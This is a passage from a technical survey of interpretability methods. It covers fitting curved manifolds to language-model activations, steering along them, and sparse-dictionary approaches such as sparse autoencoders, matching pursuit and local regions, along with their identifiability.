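S = Σ (‖W(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖ − d(yᵢ, yⱼ))² / Σ d(yᵢ, yⱼ)²

A stress of 0 means that the distances between the projected activations exactly match the hypothesised distances. The analyst repeats the procedure for every candidate shape and prefers the one with the lowest stress.

Tiblias and colleagues tested seven shapes on questions about time. Each prompt described three people doing the same thing at different times and ended with a cue for the model to complete with a name, such as "The first person that took a bus was". Five data sets covered dates, durations, times of day, how often something recurs, and twentieth-century events. Three variants changed only the question, for example by asking who did something in spring. Most of the analysis used instruction-tuned models with 2 to 3 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen and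 Gemma families.

The best-scoring shapes were intuitive and mostly the same across models: a circle for dates, a logarithmic line for durations and a set of equidistant clusters for seasons. These are the −log S scores for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, averaged over 500 resamplings of the data. Higher is better.

| Shape | Date | Season | Duration | Historical event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 1.85 | 6.31 | 1.87 | 1.81 |
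| Logarithmic line | 1.23 | 6.23 | **2.94** | 1.74 |
| Semicircle | 2.15 | 6.55 | 2.10 | **1.99** |
| Logarithmic semicircle | 1.96 | 6.43 | 2.35 | 1.92 |
| Circle | **2.27** | 6.52 | 1.87 | 1.71 |
| Discrete circle | 2.21 | 2.92 | 1.73 | 1.78 |
| Clusters | 0.46 | **6.85** | 1.16 | 0.58 |

One shape fits clearly best only for durations, and Tiblias and colleagues warn that the durations in their prompts were themselves spaced logarithmically. For dates, even a semicircle, which puts January and December at opposite ends, scores only 0.12 below the circle. In ordinary cross-validation, the best shape for most tasks was not significantly better than the shapes ranked second to fourth. The 500 resamplings did separate them, but because resampling adds no new data, this shows only that the ranking is stable, not that the second-ranked shape is wrong.

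The method cannot compare shapes if a concept has only two values, because two points have only one distance between them. When the concept was whether a month is warm or cold, six of the seven shapes scored 6.31. The seventh, the circle, scored 0 because the labels 0 and 1 fall on the same point of a circle.

There is better evidence that the activations have some structure related to the labels. When Tiblias and colleagues shuffled the labels in a test that used both starting date and duration, scores fell from a range of 2.17 to 2.60 to about 0.5. They also extended the method to surfaces, using 2,000 prompts about where people live. In all three models, a sphere scored higher than a flat map, a cylinder and distances along the Earth's surface, with a margin of 0.16 to 0.18 over the next best.

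### The Manifold Probe

Modell's Manifold Probe learns the shape from the data, so the analyst doesn't have to supply a list of candidates. It assumes that each activation is a sum of two parts:

h = φ(z) + η

Here φ(z) is the manifold's point for the concept value z, and η is the nuisance, which must be independent of z. The manifold is itself a sum,

φ(z) = u₁f₁(z) + u₂f₂(z) + …

in which each feature f is a function of the concept's value and each u is the direction that encodes it. If dates lie on a circle and z is the fraction of the year that has passed, the features are cos 2πz and sin 2πz, up to scale.

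An ordinary linear probe fixes the feature in advance, usually as z itself. This works poorly on a circle because z jumps from 1 to 0 at New Year while the activation barely moves. Even with a perfect circle and no noise, the best linear probe for z has an R² of only 0.61, although the same activations predict the cosine and the sine exactly. The Manifold Probe avoids this by searching for the feature f and the probe weights w together. It minimises

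Σᵢ (f(zᵢ) − w·hᵢ − b)² + λ₁‖w‖² + λ₂ ∫ f″(z)² dz

The first term is small if the activations linearly predict the feature f. The second is the usual penalty on large weights, and the third penalises features that fluctuate rapidly. A constant feature would be trivial to predict, so f must have mean 0 and mean square 1 over the data. Each further feature must be uncorrelated with the earlier ones. For given penalties, the search has an exact solution.

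The weights w are filters, in the terms of Haufe and colleagues. To find the matching patterns, a second regression predicts the activations from each feature, by minimising

Σᵢ ‖hᵢ − u f(zᵢ) − c‖²

The resulting directions u determine where the manifold lies in activation space. In the running example, tense has only two values, so the only possible feature is c itself, up to sign. With plenty of data and no penalty on the weights, the first stage gives the ideal probe (1, −1) and the second gives (1, 0), the direction of the difference of means. The Manifold Probe thus extends both probing and the difference of means to concepts with many values.

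Modell applied it to the language model Llama 2-7b, using the names of 29,503 songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020, and of 17,381 places in the mainland United States. Half of each set was kept for testing. For release dates, the most predictable feature was very close to the year itself, so an ordinary linear probe would have found it too. The activations also predicted several other features. After Modell rotated the top five to make each as localised as possible, they roughly separated the decades, with R² values of 0.34 to 0.44 on the test works. For places, the top feature was easier to predict than either latitude or longitude. After the same kind of rotation, many of the top 32 features picked out individual states.

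To test whether the model uses the time manifold, Modell fitted a three-dimensional version at each layer. He then added 100 · φ(z), where φ(z) is the fitted point for year z, to the activation of a title's last token, for every target year from 1950 to 2019. The model then completed a sentence about the work's release date. Across 1,400 works, steering raised the probability of an answer within two years of the target. The effect peaked at layer 8 or 14, depending on the work's decade, fell sharply after layer 15 and was gone by layer 20. It also varied a lot with the target year. The model still nearly always answered with a year, except when the target was in the 1950s. These results show that the fitted points can influence the answer, but not that following the curve works better than following a straight line, because Modell's baseline was the unsteered model.

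### What the fits assume

Both methods require the analyst to know the concept's coordinate, which can be hard to identify even for simple concepts. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. They began with probes and patching but made little progress, because they didn't yet know to distinguish the number of characters so far in the line from the line's width. They identified the right quantities only after examining features from a sparse dictionary, which needs no labels.

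The concept must also be independent of the nuisance, for the same reason as with a difference of means. If most of the older works in a data set were films and most of the newer ones were songs, part of the fitted curve would represent the difference between films and songs.

Supervised multidimensional scaling can also only rank the shapes it is given, so it still ranks one of them first when the true shape isn't among them. The Manifold Probe instead assumes that the features are smooth and that there are many more examples than dimensions. Modell estimates that probing a state-of-the-art model might require tens of thousands of examples, and suggests first reducing the activations to their principal components if fewer are available.

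### Whether networks use the shapes

A network's activations can form a shape that the network doesn't use. In the study of temporal reasoning, the Qwen and Gemma models formed clear shapes but did no better than chance on the questions. However, Tiblias and colleagues found that adding noise to the fitted subspace reduced Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's accuracy, even when the subspace had only two dimensions. Noise in random subspaces of fewer than 100 dimensions had no detectable effect. The model therefore relies on information in the fitted subspace, but the noise destroys all the information there, so the test doesn't show whether it matters how that information is arranged.

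Steering along the curve is a more specific test. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) fitted splines through average activations for weekdays, months, letters and ages in Llama 3.1 8B. When they moved an activation along the weekday spline from one day to another, the model's answer passed through the days in between. When they moved it in a straight line between the same endpoints, the probability jumped between days that aren't neighbours, and sometimes unrelated words became more likely than any day. Sarfati and colleagues saw a similar effect with normal distributions when they steered from a mean of 300 towards 700. Moving in a straight line made the predicted distribution much wider on the way, while following the curve mostly preserved its width.

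But smooth steering doesn't prove that the points between the labels mean anything. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) noted that Wurgaft and colleagues had steered at layer 28, close to the output. When Gupta and colleagues steered the same model at layer 2, its behaviour changed in steps, little near each weekday and rapidly in between.

Gupta and colleagues also looked for concepts that might occupy the gaps between days. The time of day was a natural candidate, since late on Monday is close to Tuesday. But moving activations halfway to the next day along the ring changed the model's prediction of the hour by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large step in a direction outside the ring changed it by one to two hours. Prompts that were uncertain between two days moved activations towards the centre of the ring rather than around it. In ordinary web text,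 the activations formed seven separate clusters once they had removed the shift common to all seven days in each context. This is good evidence that the weekday ring is seven points in a circle. The result may not carry over to years or colours, because it is most likely for a concept with only seven values.

The most detailed evidence that a network computes with a curve comes from Gurnee and colleagues' work on line breaks. The model's average activations for counts of 1 to 150 characters in the current line formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of their variance. A linear probe could still predict the count with an R² of 0.985, so a probe's high accuracy does not show that a model stores a quantity along a straight line. Removing the six dimensions substantially worsened the model's predictions only when the next token was a line break. Replacing the average activation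 for the true count with the average for another count, within the same six dimensions, changed whether the model started a new line.

Gurnee and colleagues also explain what the curve is for. The model must detect when the count i is slightly less than the line width k. If both lay on straight lines, an attention head comparing them would compute something like i × k, which keeps growing and has no peak near the end of the line. On a circle, where each number has its own angle, the comparison gives the cosine of the difference between the angles, which is largest when i and k match. Rotating one circle slightly moves the peak to widths a few characters above the count. The heads they found do something very similar with the more complicated curve. A head's weights raise the maximum cosine similarity between the probe vectors for count and width from about 0.25 to almost 1, with the peak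 at widths just above the count. Several heads with different offsets together give a precise estimate of the space left.

This pattern doesn't hold for every ordered quantity. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (Bassi and Tomar, 2026) looked for similar curves in four other tasks, using two Gemma models and one Qwen model. The curves appeared when the model could work out the value from the token itself. The representations had more dimensions or no coherent shape when the model had to combine information from several positions or extract meaning from the text.

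In September 2026, Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, described a task in which the curve seems unnecessary. They asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for the larger of two numbers. The activations for numbers were curved, but patching along a single direction was enough to change the answer. For example, patching from a prompt with 60 and 10 into one with 3 and 10 made the model answer 3, so it treated the first number as the larger one. The model encodes the two numbers y₁ and y₂ along separate directions and adds them:

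v₁f₁(y₁) + v₂f₂(y₂)

Neurons in the next two layers compare the numbers, first within limited ranges and then over the whole range. Freezing 12 of these neurons greatly reduced the effect of patching. Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues found some of the directions with distributed alignment search, which can find effective directions that the network doesn't normally use. But the neurons are independent evidence for their account. The researchers claim only that the straight directions are sufficient, so the model may also compare numbers in other ways.

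The two findings are compatible because the tasks differ. Finding the larger of two numbers requires only their order, which a straight line can represent, while detecting the end of a line of text requires a response that peaks when two numbers differ by a particular amount. A network may also use different parts of the same curve for different purposes. Hindupur, Fel and Ba (2026), in *On the Dissociation of Order and Identity in Number Manifold Representations*, trained a model with one attention layer to report the largest number so far in a sequence. Its representation of the numbers 1 to 1,000 was curved, and 70% of the variance lay along one direction, which encoded their order.

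They then replaced parts of one number's representation with the corresponding parts of a larger number's. Replacing only the component along the main direction made the model treat the original number as larger in 40% of the relevant positions, but almost never changed which number it reported. Replacing everything else changed the reported number 92% of the time and rarely affected the comparison. A linear probe predicted the numbers with an R² of 0.981, but its direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.216 with the direction that controlled the comparison. The experiment shows that a network can divide a curve in this way, but a result from such a small model is weak evidence of how often large ones do.

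## Sparse dictionaries: a fitted model without labels

Gurnee and colleagues found the right quantities for their line-break study with a sparse dictionary. This model represents each activation as a sum of a few directions, and analysts fit it without labels.

### One objective, several methods

Let A be the table of activations, with one row per input. The method looks for atoms, the rows of D, and codes, the rows of Z, that minimise

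‖A − ZD‖²

This is the total squared difference between the activations and their reconstructions. Each row of Z gives the amount of every atom in one activation. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) showed that several methods that look unrelated all minimize this difference, under different constraints.

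| Constraint | Method | What an atom is |
|---|---|---|
| Each input uses exactly one atom, with code 1 | k-means | The centre of a cluster |
| Atoms have length 1 and are at right angles | Principal components | A direction of large variance |
| Z and D contain no negative numbers | Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) | A part that can be added but not subtracted |
| Each input uses at most K atoms | Sparse coding | A direction that combines with a few others at a time |

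The second constraint alone determines only the space that the atoms span, because rotating the atoms within that space gives an equally good reconstruction. The usual rule of ordering components by variance then fixes particular axes.

Each constraint makes some concepts hard to find. k-means cannot describe a photograph of a dog and a ball as "dog" plus "ball", because it assigns each input only one atom. Principal component analysis can miss a dog's head if every photograph in the data shows one, because a constant feature adds no variance. NMF can combine parts, but it needs non-negative activations. It therefore suits layers that set negative values to zero, but not a language model's residual stream, which contains both positive and negative values.

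Fel and colleagues compared the first three methods on a late layer of three image networks. Principal components gave the most accurate reconstructions, with relative errors of 0.54 to 0.73, against 0.57 to 0.75 for NMF and 0.66 to 0.84 for k-means. But the principal components changed the most when the researchers refitted them on different subsets of the images, while the k-means centres changed the least.

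NMF can also preserve much of what a network uses for its task. In *Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts*, Schrodi, Schur and colleagues (2024) extracted 3,000 atoms from an image classifier without concept labels. They then trained a new classifier that received only the similarity between each image's activation and each atom. Using about 21 atoms per image, it classified 79.0% of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 80.9% for the original network.

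### A sparse version of the running example

Sparse coding assumes that most concepts are absent from most inputs. In the running example, the tense c and the formality d are almost never zero, so every activation needs both directions and sparsity cannot help. Suppose instead that c and d mark the presence of two unrelated topics, such as music and France. Each is independently 1 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. The activation is still h = c(1, 0) + d(1, 1).

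| c | d | Activation h | Share of inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | (0, 0) | 81% |
| 1 | 0 | (1, 0) | 9% |
| 0 | 1 | (1, 1) | 9% |
| 1 | 1 | (2, 1) | 1% |

About 95% of the non-zero activations are exactly (1, 0) or (1, 1), so the two concept directions are almost visible in the raw data. Principal component analysis still misses them and returns two mixtures, (0.85, 0.53) and (0.53, −0.85). k-means with four clusters finds the four combinations of topics rather than the two topics, and with ten independent topics it would need 1,024 clusters.

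Under NMF, the atoms (1, 0) and (1, 1) fit the activations as well as (1, 0) and (0, 1) do, since both pairs reconstruct every activation without negative codes. Sparse coding favors the first pair because it uses fewer atoms per input on average (0.20 versus 0.29), so the method finds both concepts without labels.

The result depends on how many atoms the analyst allows. If each input may use only one of two atoms, the rare activation (2, 1) pulls the second atom about 4 degrees away from (1, 1). The error falls to 0.4 degrees if each topic has a probability of 0.01. If the analyst adds a third atom, the best place for it is (2, 1), which stands for "music and France". *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem with an atom for "red triangle" in place of atoms for "red" and "triangle". The combined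 atom makes the code sparser, even if the network treats colour and shape separately.

Researchers used sparse dictionaries on word representations well before they applied them to large language models. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2012 experiment that tested whether people could interpret the resulting dimensions. In such tests, people see words that score highly on one dimension, plus one word that doesn't belong, and try to spot it. Participants' precision was 46% for a dense factorisation and 92% for a sparse, non-negative one.

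### Inside a sparse autoencoder

Finding the best sparse code for an activation normally takes many steps. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to produce the code in one step, which makes it practical to process billions of activations. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reported that training the autoencoder takes orders of magnitude less computation than training the language model.

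The encoder first gives each latent a score. It subtracts a learned offset m from the activation, takes the dot product with the latent's encoder weights wⱼ, and adds a second offset bⱼ:

sⱼ = wⱼ·(h − m) + bⱼ

A sparsifying function then turns most scores into zeros. In the basic version this function is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, so the code is zⱼ = max(0, sⱼ). The decoder adds up the atoms in proportion to their codes:

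ĥ = m + z₁D₁ + z₂D₂ + …

Training adjusts the weights, offsets and atoms together to minimise

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …)

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction and the second rewards small codes. The atoms must have a fixed length. Otherwise, the autoencoder could reduce the penalty by shrinking the codes and lengthening the atoms, without making the codes any sparser (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024, *Jumping Ahead*).

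The encoder weights act as filters and the atoms as patterns. In the sparse example, the encoder weights (1, −1) and (0, 1) recover c and d exactly, while the atoms are (1, 0) and (1, 1). For steering, an analyst would therefore normally add a latent's atom, not its encoder weights.

Large autoencoders tend to leave many latents unused. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) found that up to 90% of latents could be "dead", meaning inactive on all of the last 10 million tokens. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives one explanation. If the average activation is very large compared with the variation around it, each latent's score depends mostly on how closely its encoder weights align with that average. The same few latents are then active on every input. In the extreme case,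 an autoencoder that keeps the 64 highest scores out of 8,192 would always select the same 64 latents, leaving 99.2% dead. A good value of the offset m would remove the average, but an autoencoder does not necessarily start with one.

Gao and colleagues reduced the number of dead latents by initializing each latent's encoder weights in the direction of its atom and by training dead latents to reconstruct what the active ones had missed. In their largest autoencoder, which had 16 million latents and was trained on GPT-4 activations from 40 billion tokens, only 7% of latents were dead. But when they replaced GPT-4's activations with the reconstructions, its predictions worsened to about the level of a model trained with 10% of the compute, so the part of the activations that the dictionary leaves out clearly affects those predictions.

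A sparse dictionary can reconstruct activations well without revealing any structure in them. Gao and colleagues note that an autoencoder with unlimited latents could reconstruct every activation perfectly from a single atom, the sparsest possible code, by having an atom for every direction.

### Naming the latents

Training produces numbered latents, and people or language models have to name them. The usual method is to collect inputs that activate a latent and look for what they share. Bussmann and colleagues automated this for 1,000 latents per autoencoder. They generated an explanation of each latent from example texts, then had a language model use it to predict which other texts would activate the latent.

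Such tests can pass explanations that are too broad. Gao and colleagues mention a feature that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The explanation "the word stop" scored well because it covered all the cases where the feature was active, although it also covered many where it was inactive. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues treat each description as a hypothesis and recommend testing it on unseen inputs, including near misses that fit a slightly different description. For the "stop" feature, a near miss would be "bus stop".

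### What the variants change

The basic autoencoder underestimates how strongly a concept is present. Suppose an activation equals one atom of length 1 multiplied by a. The loss is then (a − z)² + λz, which is smallest at z = a − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, a concept at strength 1 gets a code of 0.9. Most newer variants avoid this shrinkage by deciding which latents are active separately from estimating their strength.

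The table applies three sparsifying functions to two inputs, using made-up scores for three latents.

| Function | Scores 2.0, 0.9, 0.3 | Scores 2.0, 0.3, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 2.0, 0.9, 0.3 | 2.0, 0.3, 0.1 |
| ReLU, with offsets lowered by 0.4 | 1.6, 0.5, 0 | 1.6, 0, 0 |
| TopK, keeping two | 2.0, 0.9, 0 | 2.0, 0.3, 0 |
| JumpReLU, threshold 0.4 | 2.0, 0.9, 0 | 2.0, 0, 0 |

If the scores of 0.3 and below are just interference from other concepts, ReLU can remove them only by shrinking the real scores too.

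TopK, which Gao and colleagues applied to GPT-4, keeps the K highest scores and sets the others to zero. It needs no penalty, so the codes don't shrink, and the analyst sets the sparsity directly. But every input gets the same number of latents, however complicated it is. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) instead limits the total number of scores kept across a batch of inputs. With a limit of three for the two inputs in the table, it would keep 2.0 and 0.9 for the first and 2.0 for the second. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the limit, so that an input's code doesn't depend on the other inputs in its batch.

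JumpReLU learns a separate threshold θ for each latent and keeps any score above it unchanged. Its penalty is λ times the number of active latents, regardless of their strength. This is harder to train because a tiny change in θ usually changes nothing for any given input, so the slope of the loss with respect to θ is usually zero. Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore estimate the slope of the average loss, using inputs whose scores fall close to the threshold. Training raises the threshold if keeping the latent active on those inputs reduces the reconstruction error by less than λ, and lowers it if the reduction is greater.

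On Gemma 2 9B, JumpReLU's reconstructions were at least as accurate as TopK's at the same sparsity. In both, a few latents were active on more than 10% of tokens, and these tended to be harder to interpret. BatchTopK also reconstructs better than TopK, but Lamsiyah and colleagues report mixed results against JumpReLU on how much the reconstruction harms the model's predictions.

Matryoshka autoencoders change the loss instead. They require the first m latents to rebuild the activation without help from the rest, for several values of m:

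Σₘ ‖h − (reconstruction from the first m latents)‖²

The largest version that Bussmann and colleagues trained on Gemma-2-2B had 65,536 latents, with smaller dictionaries of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720 inside it. The early latents have to be useful without the later ones, which favours general concepts such as "punctuation mark", while later latents can specialise in commas or question marks. With 40 active latents per token, the autoencoder explained 70% of the variance, compared with 72% for BatchTopK, and took about 50% longer to train. But it greatly reduced absorption, in which a general latent fails to activate in some cases because a specialised latent activates instead.

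### The shapes that encoders assume

Two autoencoders can reconstruct activations equally well and still find different concepts. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) explains this using a latent's receptive field, the set of activations for which the latent is active. A latent can stand for one concept only if its receptive field matches the region where that concept's activations lie, and the encoder limits the shapes a receptive field can take.

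A ReLU or JumpReLU latent is active on one side of a flat boundary, so it suits concepts that are linearly separable from everything else. If activations for small, medium and large objects lie along a straight line in that order, a single latent can isolate the small objects or the large ones, but not the medium ones.

TopK latents compete with one another, so a latent with a high score stays inactive if enough others score higher. Their receptive fields consist of wedges that spread out from a point, which suits concepts separable by angle. TopK also assumes that every concept needs the same number of latents. A code with eight active latents loses detail when it represents a concept that varies in 30 independent ways.

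*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives exact conditions for when ReLU latents can isolate a concept. They depend on the convex hull of the concept's activations, which is the smallest region containing them that has no dents or holes. One latent can isolate the concept only if this hull doesn't touch the hull of all the other activations. Several latents that must be active together can isolate it if its hull contains none of the other activations. Medium objects meet the second condition because one latent can exclude the small objects and another the large ones. A concept that forms a ring around another concept meets neither condition, no matter how many latents must be active together. Even when latents could isolate a concept, training may fail to find them.

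Hindupur and colleagues designed an encoder called SpaDE for more varied shapes. Each latent j has a prototype, a point pⱼ in activation space, and the latent's score is −λ‖h − pⱼ‖², so latents with the closest prototypes score highest. The sparsemax function then subtracts the same amount from every score and sets negative results to zero, choosing the amount so that the codes add up to 1. For example, squared distances of 0.2, 0.6 and 1.5 with λ = 1 give codes of 0.7, 0.3 and 0. The number of active latents can vary between inputs, and a receptive field can surround a concept on all sides.

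They tested the encoders on four kinds of data, scoring latents by F1, which is 1 if a latent is active on all of a concept's inputs and no others. The first data set had clusters in two dimensions. ReLU and JumpReLU reached an F1 of 1 on a linearly separable cluster, but no more than about 0.5 on one that was not separable. TopK scored somewhat poorly on both, and SpaDE reached 1 on both.

The second data set contained five clusters that varied in 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when K exceeded the cluster's dimension, while the other encoders used more latents for clusters with more dimensions. The other two data sets came from real networks. In a small transformer trained on an artificial grammar, the best SpaDE latents matched parts of speech perfectly. In the image network DINOv2, SpaDE had the highest F1 scores across ten classes and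 a perfect score for four of them, including tench and French horn.

The results support the claim that the encoder affects which concepts an autoencoder can find. They are weaker evidence that SpaDE is a better general choice. Hindupur and colleagues studied only concepts that exclude one another, such as "noun" and "verb", which suit an encoder based on distances to prototypes. However, researchers use sparse dictionaries mainly because activations may contain many concepts at once. SpaDE also sometimes split one cluster into several.

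### Matching pursuit when atoms overlap

Computing the whole code in one step also causes a problem when two atoms point in similar directions, because an activation that contains one of them scores highly on the other too. Costa, Fel and colleagues note in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) that one-step encoding has guarantees only when every two atoms have a small cosine similarity. Related concepts, such as "dog" and "poodle", may well break that condition.

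Matching pursuit, an older algorithm that they turned into an encoder, chooses atoms one at a time. It keeps a residual r, the part of the activation that it has not yet explained, which starts as h − m. At each step it

- finds the atom Dⱼ with the largest dot product Dⱼ·r,
- adds Dⱼ·r to that atom's code, and
- replaces r with r − (Dⱼ·r)Dⱼ.

In the sparse example, the atoms scaled to length 1 are (1, 0) for music and (0.71, 0.71) for France, and their cosine similarity is 0.71. The activation (1, 1) contains only France, but its dot products with the two atoms are 1 and 1.41, so an encoder that used the atoms as its weights would wrongly detect music as well. Matching pursuit picks the France atom first, which leaves a residual of zero, so it stops with the right answer. Separate encoder weights, such as (1, −1) for music, also solve this case, but exact filters for every atom exist only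 if there are no more atoms than dimensions.

The algorithm can still make mistakes because it never revises a choice. For (2, 1), which contains both topics, the dot product is 2 with the music atom and 2.12 with the France atom. The algorithm therefore picks the France atom first and gives it a strength of 2.12 instead of the correct 1.41. That leaves only 0.5 for music instead of 1, so the algorithm finds both concepts but gets their strengths wrong.

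*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) tested the encoder on artificial data with 20 concepts in a tree: 11 parents, three of which had three children each. Directions at different levels of the tree were at right angles, while directions at the same level could overlap. The ReLU and BatchTopK autoencoders mixed up children with their parents. The Matryoshka version separated the levels but distorted the relations between siblings. Only matching pursuit recovered both the levels and the sibling relations, and it too failed when siblings overlapped heavily.

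On four image networks, matching pursuit explained more variance than the other autoencoders did with the same number of active atoms. The atoms in its dictionary were more similar to one another overall, but those it selected for any single input were less similar. Costa and colleagues found that, on handwritten digits, matching pursuit tended to select atoms resembling whole digits first and pen strokes later.

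An analyst can also stop matching pursuit early or let it continue, since each step can only reduce the error or leave it unchanged. A TopK autoencoder trained with one value of K may reconstruct worse with another, even a higher one. However, matching pursuit has to compare the residual with the whole dictionary at every step. More accurate codes also don't guarantee better concepts. Lamsiyah and colleagues, discussing efforts to close the gap between one-step encoders and full sparse coding, point out that a better solution to the sparse coding problem need not be the one that matches the intended features.

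### Local regions instead of global directions

All of these autoencoders use the same atoms everywhere in activation space. In February 2026, Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, replaced them with a mixture of factor analysers, which divides the space into regions and gives each one its own directions. An activation in region k is

h = μₖ + Wₖz + ε

Here μₖ is the region's centre, the columns of Wₖ are directions in which activations vary around it, z gives the amount of each direction, and ε is noise. The model resembles k-means with a small set of principal components inside each cluster. Fitting the model maximises the probability of the observed activations and determines the regions and their directions together.

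Sparse coding fails on the original running example, but this model can describe its two parallel lines of activations perfectly, using two regions with one direction each. The centres are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and both directions are (1, 1). The region then gives the tense, and the position within it gives the formality. Training might not find this solution, though, because Shafran and colleagues start from k-means clusters, which in this example separate formal from informal sentences.

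They fitted models with about 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 regions to 100 million activations each from Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, with ten directions per region. Some regions were narrow, such as one for the token "National", whose directions separated sports leagues from government committees. Others covered a broad theme such as film genres. Many concepts were spread across several regions. For 61% of the 670 regions they checked, at least one of the three nearest regions had the same theme.

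Shafran and colleagues then compared the method with published sparse autoencoders. They split 50 activations into parts with each method, judged whether each part made sense in its context, and weighted the parts by size. The interpretable share was 0.96 for regions and 0.29 for autoencoders. This gap probably overstates the difference, because a region model gives two parts to judge, a centre and an offset, while an autoencoder gives many. The judges also assessed offsets by comparing nearby and distant examples, but assessed autoencoder latents by existing descriptions, which may be poor.

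A second test asked whether swapping selected parts of an activation could change one fact in the model's answer, such as the continent a city is in, or which option it picked in a multiple-choice question. These are the accuracies, with Gemma first and Llama second:

| Target | Principal components | Sparse autoencoder | Local regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 70.0 / 74.0 | 71.7 / 70.6 | 85.7 / 81.6 |
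| Language | 56.0 / 57.0 | 58.9 / 56.8 | 64.0 / 67.3 |
| Country | 53.0 / 54.0 | 56.1 / 57.6 | 60.0 / 62.8 |
| Multiple-choice position | 77.9 / 74.3 | 64.9 / 65.6 | 80.2 / 70.5 |

Local regions beat the autoencoders in all eight comparisons. Distributed alignment search, which uses labels throughout, beat local regions in six of them. The regions method used labels only to select the relevant parts after fitting. On Gemma, the centres alone were enough for the three geographical facts. For multiple-choice position, using only the centres reduced accuracy from 80% to 39%, so the directions within regions contain information that the centres lack.

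Shafran and colleagues steered models by moving activations part of the way towards a region's centre. Scores for fluency and relevance to the concept were about twice as high as with autoencoder latents on Gemma, and about a third higher on Llama, except at one of the two Llama layers. Prompting the model worked better than either method. The comparison also changes both the fitted model and the way of steering, because the autoencoder method adds a direction instead of moving towards a point.

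Regions have the same weakness as clusters when concepts combine freely. In the sparse example, a model that assigns each activation to one region might need separate regions for music, France, both and neither, while a sparse dictionary needs only two atoms. Local regions are therefore more promising for concepts that exclude one another or vary differently in different contexts, while global atoms are more promising for concepts that occur in many combinations.

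## When a dictionary recovers the network's concepts and when it does not

Global atoms and local regions can both reconstruct a network's activations well while describing them in different terms. Low reconstruction error is therefore not enough to conclude that a dictionary's atoms are the network's concepts. An analyst also needs a reason to think no other dictionary would fit as well.

### Identifiability

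A fitted model is identifiable if the data and the assumptions fix the answer up to trivial changes, such as reordering or rescaling the atoms. Reconstruction alone never achieves this. For any invertible matrix T,

ZD = (ZT)(T⁻¹D)

so the atoms T⁻¹D with the codes ZT rebuild every activation exactly as well as D and Z do. Only further assumptions can rule out the alternatives. In the sparse example, only sparsity favours the true atoms, (1, 0) and (1, 1), over (1, 0) and (0, 1).

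*A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* gives a general way to check whether a set of assumptions is strong enough to recover the concepts. It treats extraction as identifying a generative model of the activations, which consists of a probability distribution over concepts and a mixing rule that turns concepts into activations, possibly with noise. Because the analyst observes only the activations, no amount of data can distinguish two models that produce the same distribution of activations, even though they may assign different concepts to the same activation.

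The framework's main theorem concerns ways of redescribing the concepts, such as swapping two of them or replacing them with mixtures. A redescription cannot be detected if the new concepts still satisfy the assumptions about concepts and some permitted mixing rule turns them into the same activations as before. If only trivial redescriptions are undetectable, the model is identifiable. The theorem also has technical conditions, mainly that the mixing rule loses no information about the concepts.

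ICA illustrates the theorem. Suppose the concepts are independent, each has variance 1, and the mixing is linear. If the concepts are Gaussian, any rotation of them passes both tests, because rotated independent Gaussians are still independent Gaussians. If at most one concept is Gaussian, only reordering and sign changes pass. The original running example meets this condition, since formality is Gaussian and tense is not, so ICA could recover both directions there, although sparse coding cannot.

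For sparse dictionaries, the theorem reproduces a 2006 result by Aharon and colleagues. The atoms are identifiable, up to order and scale, under these conditions:

- At most s concepts are active in any input, and every combination of up to s concepts occurs, at continuously varying strengths.
- Each activation is exactly a weighted sum of the active concepts' atoms.
- Any 2s atoms are linearly independent, so none of them is a weighted sum of the others.

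The third condition involves 2s because subtracting one code from a different code for the same activation would leave nonzero weights on at most 2s atoms, and the sum of those atoms with those weights would be zero. The three directions spaced 120 degrees apart in a plane satisfy the condition for s = 1, because any two of them are independent. They fail it for s = 2, which is why the sum of the first two could be mistaken for a negative amount of the third. In a space with p dimensions, more than p atoms are always dependent, so the result allows at most p/2 concepts to be active at once.

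Ordinary sparse autoencoders do not enforce the third condition. An analyst can check it after training, but an exact check is impractical for large dictionaries. A faster test uses the largest cosine similarity μ between any two atoms, since any set of fewer than 1 + 1/μ atoms is independent, but it is too strict to be useful here. Among 16,384 atoms in 768 dimensions, μ must be at least 0.035, so the test can guarantee the condition for at most 14 active latents, and researchers often use 64. Failing the test is only weak evidence that a dictionary violates the condition, because randomly placed atoms almost always satisfy the condition.

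The other conditions are more doubtful. In practice, reconstructions contain errors, nobody knows how many concepts are active at once, and some concepts never occur without others. The theorem also applies to perfect solutions with unlimited data, whereas training can stop at a worse solution.

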